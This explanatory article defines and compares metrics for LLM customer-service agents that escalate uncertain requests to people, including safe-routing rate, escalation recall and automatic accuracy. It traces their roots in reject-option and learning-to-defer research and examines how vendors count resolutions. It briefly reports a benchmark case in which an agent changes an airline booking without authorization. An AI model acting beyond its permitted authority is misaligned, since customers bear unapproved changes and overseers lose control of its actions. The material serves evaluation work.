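# Safe-routing rate and auto-resolution in LLM agents that hand uncertain cases to humans

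## What happens when an agent can either resolve a request or pass it to a person?

An LLM agent is a program built around a large language model that can write text and take actions, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or changing a booking. Companies that use such agents to serve customers rarely let them handle everything. The agent resolves some requests alone and passes the rest to a human employee, which is called escalation. An auto-resolution rate measures how much work the agent saves employees. A safe-routing rate measures how well this division of work prevents wrong automatic outcomes, though the term has several competing definitions.

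The more requests an agent resolves itself, the more labor it saves, but the more mistakes it can let through. If it escalated every request, it would make no mistakes of its own but save no labor. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent makes this choice even when nobody designed it to, because whenever it calls a tool, sends a reply or commits a change, it could have asked a person instead.

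### Where the decision can fall

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), which describes a scheme for sharing work between agents and people, gives the example of a customer who has two open orders with a shop and writes in about canceling one, leaving it unclear what should happen to the other. The agent reads the message, opens the account, finds both orders and checks the cancellation policy. It then either cancels something and tells the customer, or puts the case in a queue for an employee to handle.

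The routing layer determines whether the agent resolves a request or passes it to a person. It can be a separate model, a handful of rules, or just a line in the agent's instructions. In the last case, the same model is both the agent and the routing layer. In the customer-service agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), signals from the conversation can prompt a handoff, but a fixed rule that tracks clarifying questions and earlier requests for a human determines whether it goes ahead. A single keyword in one message is not enough to trigger a handoff.

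A routing layer can act as soon as a request arrives, before the agent has done any work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized field experiment on such a system, which Alibaba ran on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. The system sorted incoming chats into those with a standardized problem, which the agent could attempt, and those that went straight to a worker. Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the study were in the first group.

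*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, calls a filter that screens requests before they reach the model a separated rejector. It works with any model, saves that model from processing the cases it rejects, and makes the reason for each decision visible. Its weakness is that it has no information about what the model would do with a request. It can detect a request unlike anything in the training data, but it is much worse at detecting a familiar-looking request that the agent will get wrong, such as the one from the customer with two orders, whose message looks like an ordinary cancellation. One remedy is to ask the customer some questions first. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a triage agent that asks for details before it routes the case.

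The agent can also make this decision partway through the work. The ambiguity in our customer's case appears only once the agent has opened the account. Under CHAP, the agent can then ask a human colleague a short question, with fixed options and a default if nobody replies in time, and continue with the answer. Or it can declare that it is abstaining and give a category, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies, which opens an escalation. *ShopEase* (2026), a support system made of several cooperating agents, places its escalation step after retrieving the customer's context and the relevant policy but before writing a reply.

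Taobao also used an algorithm to monitor each chat while the agent was handling it, and the human supervisor could step in at any time. Of 11,069 such chats, the agent finished 35.0% with no escalation. The algorithm escalated 44.1% because the problem exceeded the agent's abilities and 8.6% because it detected frustration or doubt in the customer. In the remaining 12.3%, the supervisor took over before the algorithm escalated. These chats were already a small, standardized slice of the traffic, selected on arrival, yet a person still had to take over almost two out of three. Stronger models than this 2024 system would presumably finish more, but the results suggest that many chats may still need routing after they are sorted on arrival.

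Finally, the routing layer can wait until the agent has a result and then either release it or hold it back. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model, the agent makes a prediction, estimates the probability that it is right, and weighs the harm from an error against the use of a person's time. A decision at this point can draw on the most evidence, including the result itself, but the agent has to do the work even if no one uses the result.

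Agents that act during a task pose a more serious problem. If the agent canceled both orders at its third step, withholding its final message does not restore them. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that early errors carry forward through a long task, so a confidence score at the final step comes too late, and the system needs an estimate of its reliability while the task is still running.

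When an agent escalates a case, it has to give the employee enough information to continue. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the minimum a handoff should include: the original request word for word, what the agent has done and what failed, the reason for escalating with its evidence, the saved state of the task, and a suggested next step, labeled as a suggestion. An employee who receives only "customer wants to cancel" would have to rediscover the second order.

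### The four outcomes

Requests can be sorted into four groups by whether the agent resolved the request alone and whether the agent's own result was, or would have been, right. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015) sort classifier results the same way in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which its agent would get 800 right and 200 wrong. The routing layer lets the agent resolve 700 alone and escalates the other 300 to a person.

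| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved alone | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Escalated | 135 | 165 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

In the 665 cases, the agent cancels the correct order and nobody else needs to look. In the 35, it makes a mistake, such as cancelling both orders, and the customer finds out when the second parcel never arrives. A safe-routing rate is chiefly about these 35 cases, because the mistake takes effect without a person checking it. The 165 escalations were needed because the agent would have made a mistake on its own. In the other 135, an employee spends a few minutes reaching the answer the agent already had or would have reached.

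The routing layer in the example catches more errors than random escalation would. With no escalation, 200 wrong results would reach customers. Escalating 300 requests at random would catch about 60 of these errors and miss about 140. The layer also escalates 300 requests but misses only 35 errors. A perfect layer would escalate exactly the 200 requests that the agent would get wrong and leave the other 800 to the agent.

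The table treats an escalation as needed when the agent would have been wrong, but a service may reserve some cases for people however capable the agent is. CHAP's "authority boundary" category covers these cases. The simplest way to handle them is to count an automatic resolution as wrong if the agent had no authority to make it, even if an employee would have resolved the case the same way.

Operators of a running service can directly observe only the totals of 700 and 300. Nobody checked the 700 at the time, so separating the 35 from the 665 takes a later audit or a complaint. For the 300 that go to an employee, the agent may never produce an answer. If the routing layer acts after the agent has finished, the agent's draft is on file and someone can compare it with what the employee did. When routing happens before the agent starts, there is no draft, so operators have to run the agent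 on the escalated requests afterwards to learn which ones it would have got right.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The choice between answering and handing over is much older than language models. In the 1950s C. K. Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks and other business documents. Poor printing made some numerals ambiguous. His 1957 paper, which Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints, gives the machine one output for each character and an additional one for "reject". A correct reading has the lowest cost, a rejection costs more, and a misreading usually costs far more, since Chow regarded undetected errors as the most serious concern in the design. The resulting rule is to accept the most probable character if its probability, given the scanned signal, reaches a threshold β, and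 otherwise to reject:

β = (cost of misreading − cost of rejecting) / (cost of misreading − cost of reading correctly)

If the penalty for a misreading is ten times the penalty for a rejection, and a correct reading has no penalty, the threshold β is 0.9. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate. Almost seventy years later, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju arrived at the same threshold for LLM agents, assuming no penalty for correct actions. Chow's proof assumes that the machine has the true probabilities, and he conceded that realistic estimates of the noise behind them are hard to get. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

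It is also often hard to put a number on the harm of a bad decision, such as a self-driving system handing control back to the driver at the wrong moment. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) have the user set a tolerable error rate instead. Their selective classifier pairs an ordinary classifier with a function that accepts or withholds each answer, and it aims to answer as many cases as possible within that error rate. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the invented example, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 35 out of 700, or 5%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, their method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the classifier's five best guesses at most 2% of the time, while still answering almost 60% of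 cases.

Both lines of work optimize the model but don't specify what happens to the cases it declines. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) includes the person in an approach called learning to defer. The model either predicts or passes the case to an outside decision-maker, and training scores the system's final decision. The paper's example is a model that is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma. Considered alone, the model should decline these cases. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain guess. The older approach is a special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

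Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to learn a classifier and a rejector from samples of an expert's decisions. Their training objective is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing it leads to the best possible rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that with a restricted family of models, the objective can miss a perfect solution even when the family contains one.

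### Refusals and larger models

In the literature above, "reject" means that the machine withholds its answer, but a customer whose request is rejected has received an answer. An agent that denies a refund because the return window has closed has resolved the request without a person, correctly if the policy forbids the refund and incorrectly if it does not. A refusal therefore belongs in the top row of the table unless a person takes the case.

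In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) build a guard model around this difference. It reviews each action an agent proposes and decides whether to execute it, ask a human or refuse it. They argue that guards that only sort actions into safe and unsafe confuse actions that are harmful in themselves with actions that are fine if the user wants them. In their test set of 1,436 proposed steps, the correct label was "ask" for 34.0% and "refuse" for 27.7%. They assembled that set to train and test a guard, so these shares are weak evidence of how often either case comes up in ordinary service.

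*SCOPE* (2026) counts an agent's reply as escalation if it provides a live transfer, a ticket that a human specialist will handle, notice that a human will get in touch, or a link that the agent explicitly presents as an immediate live chat with a person. Declining the request, apologizing or asking a clarifying question does not count. Neither does giving out a phone number or the address of a general help page. If it did, the count would include customers who were sent to a phone line and left the chat without anyone taking on their case.

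Some authors also use "escalation" for a switch from a cheap model to an expensive one. In the coding tasks of *The Handoff Tax* (2026), the cheap model scored 85.0 at a cost of $0.017 and the expensive one 95.0 at $0.057, while runs that started on the cheap model and switched late scored 94.0 at $0.024. Switching can save money with little loss in score, but no person checks the result, so a wrong answer reaches the customer like any other automatic mistake. One system can use both kinds of escalation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a medical system in which a first agent escalates to a second agent, which can then escalate to a human clinician. Only the escalation to the clinician moves a case into the bottom row of the table.

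## How should a safe-routing rate be defined?

Neither "safe-routing rate" nor "safe-route rate" has a standard definition, and similar names in recent work refer to other things. SafeRoute, the router in *SafeRoute-MAS* (2026), deletes some of the messages that cooperating agents send one another, and its safety test limits how often it deletes a helpful one. RelayOps, a telecom customer-service agent, escalates to people, but its published figures cover something narrower, the accuracy of the small model that sorts incoming messages by topic. In *RelayOps Intent Classifier (Qwen2.5-1.5B LoRA)*, venkatamanideep reports that this model was right on 99.9% of 726 synthetic test messages and on 23 of 24 difficult ones written by hand. Sorting accuracy can't stand in for a safe-routing rate, because an agent can correctly recognize a request to reset a device and still reset the wrong one.

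Anyone who quotes a safe-routing rate therefore has to say what it counts. At least three quantities could reasonably go by that name.

### Three candidates

In the earlier example, the service's agent resolves 700 of 1,000 requests alone and gets 35 of those wrong. It sends the other 300 to employees, and would have gotten 165 of them wrong.

One candidate is the share of all requests that do not end in a wrong automatic resolution:

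(a) 1 − wrong automatic resolutions / all requests = 1 − 35/1,000 = 96.5%

Another is escalation recall. Of the requests that should have gone to a human, it gives the share that did:

(b) needed escalations / all requests that needed a human = 165/200 = 82.5%

The last is the agent's accuracy on the requests it resolves alone, or automatic accuracy for short:

(c) right automatic resolutions / all automatic resolutions = 665/700 = 95%

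All three definitions use the same 35 mistakes but measure them against different totals of 1,000, 200 and 700 requests. A vendor could therefore accurately advertise this system as 96.5% safe even though it misses more than one in six of the cases that needed a person. From here on, "safe-routing rate" means (a), for reasons that depend on how the three definitions are related.

A fourth figure, escalation precision, is the share of escalated requests that needed a human, 165/300 or 55%. The agent would have handled the other 45% correctly, so escalating them gave the employees unnecessary work.

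### How the measures are linked

For a wrong automatic resolution to happen, the agent has to resolve the request alone and get it wrong. The auto-resolution rate is 70% and the selective risk, the error rate among those requests, is 5%, so:

safe-routing rate = 1 − auto-resolution rate × selective risk = 1 − 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.965

The same number follows from the agent's errors. The agent would get 20% of all requests wrong if it handled everything, which is its base error rate, and the routing layer misses 17.5% of those:

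safe-routing rate = 1 − base error rate × (1 − escalation recall) = 1 − 0.20 × 0.175 = 0.965

This second equation holds only if "needed a human" means that the agent would have been wrong. Rearranging it gives a useful reading of recall:

escalation recall = (safe-routing rate − (1 − base error rate)) / base error rate = (0.965 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.825

Without escalation, 80% of requests would end well. The routing layer raises that to 96.5%, which is 82.5% of the way from 80% to 100%. This 82.5% is the recall, so recall is the safe-routing rate rescaled to be zero when nothing is escalated.

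Precision equals the base error rate times recall, divided by the share of requests escalated, which here gives 0.20 × 0.825 / 0.30 = 0.55. If a service escalates 30% of its requests and its agent would get only 20% wrong, precision can't exceed 67%, even if the routing layer catches every error. Low precision may therefore mean that the layer picks cases badly, or just that the operator has chosen to escalate a large share of requests.

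### Escalating everything

Suppose the routing layer sends all 1,000 requests to employees. The agent does no useful work, but its safe-routing rate is 100% because it makes no automatic mistakes. Escalation recall is also 100%, because all 200 requests that needed a human reach one. Automatic accuracy is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

*Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026) proposes measures for agents that match records referring to the same entity. It does not rely on a single safety metric, because a system that defers every case could appear safe while resolving very little. It also leaves a rate undefined when no case qualifies for its denominator, which is better than reporting 0% or 100%, since a reader could mistake either for a result.

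*R2V Agent* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a small model could call on a larger one. On TextWorld, a set of text-based games, a simple hand-built router reached a 98.4% success rate by escalating 99.9% of the time. The paper's own router reached 98.2% while escalating 41.7% of the time. The hand-built router looks slightly better on success rate alone, though it had in effect stopped using the small model.

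Automatic accuracy is also open to this objection. It is undefined when the agent resolves nothing, but an agent that resolves one very easy request and escalates the other 999 scores 100%. An operator who reports any of the three measures must therefore report the auto-resolution rate with it.

### Why count against all requests?

The main reason to prefer (a) is that it tracks how many customers receive a wrong result that nobody checked, which automatic accuracy doesn't. If the service above became much more cautious and resolved only 100 requests alone, getting 10 wrong, the number of wrong automatic outcomes would fall from 35 to 10. The safe-routing rate would rise to 99%, but automatic accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%.

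The difference is large in real data too. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) splits school math problems between a cheap model and an expensive one. It counts a violation when the cheap model gets a question wrong that the expensive one would have gotten right. A naive threshold sent every question to the cheap model, and 35.4% were violations. A stricter method sent it 36.7% of the questions, and 28.0% of those were violations. The share of the cheap model's questions without a violation rose modestly, from 64.6% to 72.0%. But violations fell from 35.4% of all questions to about 10.3%, so the safe-routing rate, counting only violations as wrong, rose from 64.6% to 89.7%.

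The safe-routing rate is also easier to measure than recall. An operator can estimate it by auditing a sample of the 700 automatic resolutions. Recall also requires the agent's own results on the 300 escalated requests, which may not exist. Because the safe-routing rate and the auto-resolution rate have the same denominator, a manager can convert both directly into numbers of customers.

This rate is a poor measure of the routing layer when the agent is rarely wrong. Suppose an agent would get only 20 of 1,000 requests wrong. Its safe-routing rate is 98% with no routing layer, 99% with a layer that catches half the errors, and 99.8% with one that catches nine in ten. Those layers perform very differently, but the rates are all within two points of each other. The agent in the running example scores only 96.5%, even though its layer catches 82.5% of its errors. The difference in this rate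 between the two systems mostly reflects how often each agent is wrong.

The remedy is to report the safe-routing rate alongside its floor, which is what the agent would score with no escalation. If both are 98%, a buyer can see that the routing layer contributes nothing. If nobody has run the agent on the escalated requests, the floor is unknown, and a high safe-routing rate is evidence about the whole system but very weak evidence about its routing.

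The rate also counts every escalated request as safe, whatever the employee then does with it. Whether that is justified depends on how well employees resolve the requests they receive, which is a separate question from whether the right requests were escalated.

### When does a request need a human?

So far, "needed a human" has meant that the agent would have been wrong. Two other common reasons for needing a human are that the agent lacks the evidence to decide, or that it lacks the authority to, however good its answer is.

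*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) uses the evidence ground in a simulated credit pipeline. Each case needs several kinds of evidence from outside providers, which may fail to respond. If any of the evidence behind the compliance decision is missing, the pipeline should escalate, even if a guess would have been right. The silent-decision rate is the share of these undecidable cases that the pipeline decided anyway. It was 55.1% for a version that ignored whether the evidence had arrived.

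Sometimes, though, the customer should supply a missing fact, rather than an employee. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) checks a list of rules in a fixed order and labels each request by the first that applies. The label is "escalate" when only an authorized human can permit the action or when the policy requires review. It is "ask for clarification" when a required value is missing and only the customer can supply it. Under these rules, the agent that can't tell which of two orders to cancel should ask the customer. It should escalate if only the company can settle the missing point, such as whether an exception to the returns policy applies.

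*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents that work alongside people, uses the authority ground. Thirty-five of its tasks involve protected actions, which require human authorization. Its Safety Rate is the share of these tasks in which the agent never carries out a protected action without approval. In one airline task, an agent running alone kept a customer in business class when they wanted economy, and also changed the booking without permission. The wrong cabin would count against the agent under any definition, but under the Safety Rate the unauthorized change would count even if the agent had booked the right seat.

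*SCOPE*, the policy-checking system described earlier, tests another rule of this type. A customer is entitled to a human after raising the same unresolved problem three times, even if the wording changes. A message that adds a new question or new information does not count. The rule applies whether or not the agent's answer was right, so an agent that repeats a correct answer four times has still failed to escalate.

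The same request can get a different label on each ground. Suppose a customer with two open orders writes "please cancel my order", and the agent cancels the more recent one without asking, which happens to be the one the customer meant. By outcome, no human was needed, and the case belongs with the 665 correct automatic resolutions. By evidence, the agent should not have acted, because nothing in the account or the message showed which order the customer meant. By authority, the answer depends on the agent's cancellation limit, which the customer never sees. If the limit is $500, the agent was allowed to cancel an $80 order but would have needed approval for a $900 one.

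The choice of which reasons justify escalation can change all the figures. Suppose 25 of the 665 correct automatic resolutions were lucky guesses made without enough evidence, and 45 of the 135 escalated requests that the agent would have gotten right also lacked evidence. The routing layer's behavior stays the same, but counting missing evidence as a reason for escalation changes the results as follows.

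| | Human needed if the agent is wrong | Human needed if the agent is wrong or lacks evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-routing rate | 965/1,000 = 96.5% | 940/1,000 = 94.0% |
| Escalation recall | 165/200 = 82.5% | 210/270 = 77.8% |
| Automatic accuracy | 665/700 = 95.0% | 640/700 = 91.4% |
| Escalation precision | 165/300 = 55.0% | 210/300 = 70.0% |

On the stricter reading the layer lets through more cases it should have stopped, but it also wastes less of the employees' time.

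The earlier convention, which counts an unauthorized automatic resolution as wrong, also covers some cases of missing evidence. If a rule requires certain evidence before anyone may decide, as in Akhtyamov's compliance checks, an agent that acts without it exceeds its authority. Where no such rule exists, a guess counts as wrong only if its result is wrong, so operators who want to know how often their agent guesses should track that separately. This is often easier than tracking wrong results, because a program can detect a missing document when the agent acts, while a wrong result may take weeks to surface.

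The reasons an agent gives for escalating are useful for the same purpose. *CHAP* has the agent record a category each time it abstains, and suggests treating a high abstention rate as a sign of missing tools, gaps in the knowledge base, unclear policies or badly set limits on what the agent may do. Each of these problems needs a different fix, and adjusting the confidence threshold would not fix any of them.

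The rate also depends on when the agent's actions are inspected. A further measure from Wu and colleagues, the Action Safety Rate, marks a task safe only if every action was safe. An agent that cancels both orders, notices the mistake, and restores one of them leaves the account in the right final state but fails this stricter check. The stricter check is better for agents whose actions take effect immediately, since the warehouse may act on the cancellation before the agent reverses it.

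### Would escalating have helped?

Under some definitions, a case needed escalation only if the recipient would have handled it better than the agent. This condition is common in research on switching from a cheap model to an expensive one, and it greatly changes the number of cases that count as needing escalation.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, gave 250 math problems to a small model and to one about twelve times its size. The small model was wrong on 62.8% of the problems. The large model was right on only 20.0% of the 250 where the small one failed, and both were wrong on the other 42.8%. The number of problems that needed escalation is therefore 157 if every error by the small model counts, or 50 if only the errors that the large model would fix count.

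They then tested a warning signal based on how much ten sampled answers from the small model disagreed in meaning. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The signal scored 0.871 at detecting that the small model was wrong, 0.734 at detecting that escalation would fix the answer, and 0.639 at detecting that the large model was wrong. A paper could honestly report any of the three as the quality of its escalation signal. The drop makes sense because the signal comes only from the small model, so it can reflect the large model's abilities only to the extent that both models find the same questions hard.

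Leaving out cases that no model in the system could solve can also make a router look better or worse than it is. *SAFE-Cascade* (Dwivedi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about charts, starting with a text-only model and escalating to one that can see the image. On 375 test questions, the paper reports 152 correct escalations, 35 unnecessary ones and 22 missed ones, which gives a precision of 81.3% and a recall of 87.4%. Both figures leave out 106 "hard cases", which, judging by the paper's totals, are questions that neither model answered correctly.

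If escalations went to a person, these 106 cases would be among those that most needed one. The system escalated 274 of all questions (73.1%), which implies that it escalated 87 of the hard cases and accepted a wrong text-only answer on the other 19. Including those 19 raises the number of wrong answers let through from 22 to 41 and lowers the safe-routing rate from 94.1% to 89.1%. Recall falls slightly to 85.4%, and precision rises to 87.2%. These recalculated figures are approximate because the published ones are slightly inconsistent. The counts allow at most 247 correct final answers (65.9%), but the reported accuracy is 69.1%.

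For handoffs to people, it is better to leave the employee's ability out of the definition. Otherwise a routing layer's score would change whenever the company hired better staff, even if the layer stayed the same. The employee's ability still matters for deciding which cases to escalate, as the earlier work on learning to defer showed, but it is better measured separately.

### Who applies the label?

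A benchmark with an answer key can label outcomes automatically, and code can label rule-based grounds if the facts are structured. Akhtyamov's simulation uses code to label missing evidence. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* also attaches a short proof to each label, listing the rule that applied and the earlier rules that did not.

Conversations are harder to label because deciding whether a customer has raised "the same problem" three times takes judgment, so *SCOPE* used human annotators for its escalation dialogues. The 286 test dialogues include 69 in which the agent should have escalated and didn't, and 70 in which it escalated too early. Because the dataset's builders chose these proportions, they don't measure how often agents make either mistake. The dialogues can still be used to test language models as labelers. Given the written policy, GPT-5.5 judged the agent's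 decision correctly in 89% of dialogues and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 78%, though newer models have since replaced both.

Labeling outcomes with a model that is 89% accurate would badly distort a safe-routing rate. Suppose the model labels the 700 automatic resolutions in the running example and mislabels 11% of both the correct and the wrong ones. It would flag about 31 of the 35 real mistakes, plus about 73 correct resolutions. The operator would count 104 wrong outcomes instead of 35 and report a safe-routing rate of 89.6% instead of 96.5%. False alarms outnumber real mistakes here because so few automatic resolutions are wrong. Having a person check the 104 flagged cases would remove most of the distortion and take far less time than checking all 700.

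Labelers can also disagree about whether a handoff counts as a success. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) describes a telecom case in which the agent correctly finds that a customer's SIM card has locked and transfers the customer to a human, because unlocking it takes an action that the agent can't perform. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, acting as judges under identical instructions, sometimes marked the task a success and sometimes a failure in similar conversations. Harder tasks are more likely to end in a handoff, so the inconsistency mostly affects them. Judges need explicit instructions that a warranted escalation is a correct outcome, and a separate question about whether the agent resolved the request.

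### Published names for these measures

Several of the measures above are closely related to the three candidates but have different names. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying agents in companies, has the most direct match. It defines selective risk as the probability of failure among cases whose routing score reaches the threshold, which is exactly one minus automatic accuracy. *Helping Customers in Distress*, the triage agent mentioned earlier, reports "handoff precision" and "handoff recall", both above 90%. The other measures need some restating before they can be compared with the candidates.

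| Published name | Nearest counterpart | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate (Uddin and Bauer) | 1 − automatic accuracy | Counts only errors that the expensive model would have avoided |
| Silent-decision rate (Akhtyamov) | 1 − escalation recall | Covers only cases with missing evidence |
| Safety Rate on authorization tasks (Wu and colleagues) | Escalation recall | Covers only cases needing approval; also counts a task as safe if the agent never attempts the protected action |
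| Missed escalation, as a share of all requests (Dwivedi and colleagues) | 1 − safe-routing rate | Leaves out errors that the stronger model would also have made |
| Wasted escalation (Pishehvar and colleagues) | 1 − escalation precision | Escalates to a larger model |
| Safe Resolution Coverage (*Constraining the Commit Boundary*) | Safe-routing rate − share escalated | Gives credit only for cases resolved correctly and safely |

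Differences in denominator cause the most confusion. The violation rate is a share of the requests the agent kept, while the missed-escalation rate is a share of all requests. If the agent auto-resolves 20% of requests, a 5% violation rate means one bad outcome in every 100 requests, whereas a 5% missed-escalation rate means five.

The silent-decision rate is even further from being a share of all traffic, because it is calculated only over undecidable cases. Only 15.6% of Akhtyamov's cases were undecidable, so silent decisions on 55.1% of those amount to about 8.6% of the total. An agent with a low silent-decision rate can still give many wrong answers on cases where all the evidence was present.

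### Weighting by severity

All these rates count a wrong delivery estimate and a wrongly canceled $900 order as one mistake each. *RADE* (2026) argues that a routing layer should consider how severe a failure would be as well as how likely the answer is to be right. It also argues that the layer should still be able to escalate after the agent has answered, in case retrieval fails or the evidence conflicts. A safe-routing rate should likewise account for the severity of each mistake.

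One way to include severity is to give each request a weight for the harm that a wrong automatic result would do:

weighted safe-routing rate = 1 − total weight of wrong automatic resolutions / total weight of all requests

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 requests are minor, with a weight of 1, and 100 are serious because they involve money or cancellations, with a weight of 20. The total weight is 2,900. With 35 mistakes, the unweighted rate is 96.5% regardless of which requests they fall on. If 30 of the mistakes are minor and 5 are serious, their total weight is 130 and the weighted rate is 95.5%. If 15 are minor and 20 are serious, their total weight is 415 and the weighted rate is 85.7%.

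Somebody has to choose the weight of 20, and a company choosing it for its own product has an obvious interest in the result. Reporting a separate safe-routing rate for each class of request removes the need for weights. The rate on serious requests is 95% in the first case and 80% in the second. The operator still has to decide which requests are serious, but a customer or regulator can inspect that list much more easily than they can dispute a number. The drawback is that each rate rests on a smaller sample. With only 100 serious requests, each mistake moves the rate by one percentage point, so an operator needs to audit a much larger share of serious requests than of other requests.

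## How is auto-resolution counted, and what do deployed services report?

The running example treats the agent's 700 automatic resolutions as a known number. In a live service, somebody has to decide when a request counts as resolved, and often the only evidence is that the customer stopped writing. Customers stop writing when their problem is solved, but also when they give up, decide to phone instead, or wrongly believe the problem is solved and come back later.

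### Resolution, containment and deflection

Containment is the share of contacts that never reach a human employee. Nicole (2026) points out in *Conversation to Completion redefines contact center AI* that a contained call can still leave the customer without an answer. She quotes a product head at Zoom, who recalls that many of his customers measured only containment a year or 18 months earlier.

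Deflection counts contacts that would have gone to an employee and didn't, for example because the customer read a help article instead of opening a ticket, so it depends on a guess about what the customer would otherwise have done. Resolution means the problem is solved. If the agent answers our customer with two orders by linking to a general page about cancellations, and the customer leaves annoyed, the contact is contained and arguably deflected, but not resolved. My AskAI's *Containment vs deflection vs resolution*, a blog post from a company that sells such agents, warns buyers that three vendors can each pitch 85% and mean different things.

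In April 2026, Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, gave examples of conversations it accuses other vendors of counting as resolved. In one, a customer complains of a double charge, the agent replies that it will look into it, and the chat times out. In another, a customer who can't log in is transferred to an employee, but nobody is available and the call drops. Zendesk has an interest in making its competitors look lax, but software that records only how a conversation ended could easily miscount both cases.

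Figures from Salesforce's help site suggest that resolution and deflection can differ widely. In 2025, VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%* reported that the site's agent resolved 84% of customer queries, while the number of support cases fell by only 5%. If most of those queries would otherwise have become cases, the fall should have been much larger. Many of these customers may have been able to find the answer in the help pages anyway, or demand may have grown in the meantime. In either case, a manager who used the 84% to plan staffing would have greatly overestimated the fall in cases.

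A later figure for the same site is lower. *Agentforce’s 2.6M Support Chats at 63% Resolution Set the Benchmark* (2026) cites a Salesforce announcement of 2.6 million conversations by April 2026 and a 63% resolution rate. The two percentages alone don't show whether the agent became worse, the questions became harder, or Salesforce changed how it counts resolutions.

### What providers count as resolved

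Providers that charge per resolution have to write down what counts as one. According to its pricing page, Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for Fin, its customer-service agent, and counts two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies with something like "that helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help and doesn't reply for 24 hours. Intercom acknowledges that assumed resolutions include frustrated customers who leave, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates.

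Intercom deducts the resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. This rule doesn't cover customers who seek help through another channel, as someone who discovers a wrongly canceled order days later might do by phoning the shop.

Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* says that if a customer asks for a person but goes quiet without providing the information Fin is set to collect before the handoff, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. By most of the standards discussed earlier, this is a missed escalation. A conversation can also still count as resolved after an employee joins the chat, provided Fin had answered and the customer had not asked for more help. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's customer forum, bosbeest objects that employees would have little reason to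 write to a customer in the same chat except to solve the problem.

Intercom also charges the same $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the business set up to end by passing the case to an employee. These handoffs do not count toward Fin's resolution rate, so estimates of auto-resolution based on the number of billed outcomes will be too high.

Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* describes the session outcomes in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. A session is "resolved confirmed" if the user confirms success. For agents that plan their own steps, a session is "resolved implied" if it times out while the agent is not waiting for the user. A session that times out after 30 minutes without counting as resolved or escalated is "abandoned". Developers can also set a tool's outcome in code, in which case "resolved confirmed" may mean only that a programmer considered the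 step a success.

Both companies interpret a customer's silence based on what the agent did last. Fin counts silence after an answer as a resolution, but not silence after a clarifying question. This creates an incentive to give vague answers instead of asking questions. If our customer leaves after the agent asks which of the two orders to cancel, the operator records an abandonment, but if the customer leaves after a vague answer about cancellations, the operator records a resolution. Two agents could lose the same number of customers, and the one that asked more questions would have the lower resolution rate.

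Zendesk waits longer before counting a resolution and adds an AI check. Under the rules it published for its 2024 pricing, a chatbot conversation could count as an automated resolution after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation found the bot's response relevant. If the bot generated a reply that linked to help articles, the customer did not have to click on any of them. A relevant reply can still leave the problem unsolved. The April 2026 post describes a stricter check, in which an AI reviews the whole conversation to confirm that the problem was solved.

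Software can also count a conversation as resolved when the request has only moved to another channel. In a comment on Zendesk's help site, a business complained that this happened when its bot told customers the office was closed and linked to a ticket form. Any customer who filled in the form would still need an employee the next morning.

Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes verified resolutions, where additional signals confirm a complete and satisfactory outcome, from contained resolutions, where the agent handled a meaningful request without human involvement or follow-up. Until May 2026, Zendesk calculated its resolution rate by dividing verified resolutions by all conversations. It now adds contained resolutions to the numerator. A service with 450 verified and 250 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations would have reported 45% under the old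 formula and 70% under the new one.

Zendesk warned its customers to expect an increase, still bills only for verified resolutions, and is relabeling up to two years of past conversations to keep trends comparable. But anyone who compares a report saved in April with one from June will see a false improvement. The new rate also fits poorly with the advice in Zendesk's *Automated resolution rate* to exclude "contained" interactions in which the user gave up, since it is hard to see how an operator would identify them without a confirming signal.

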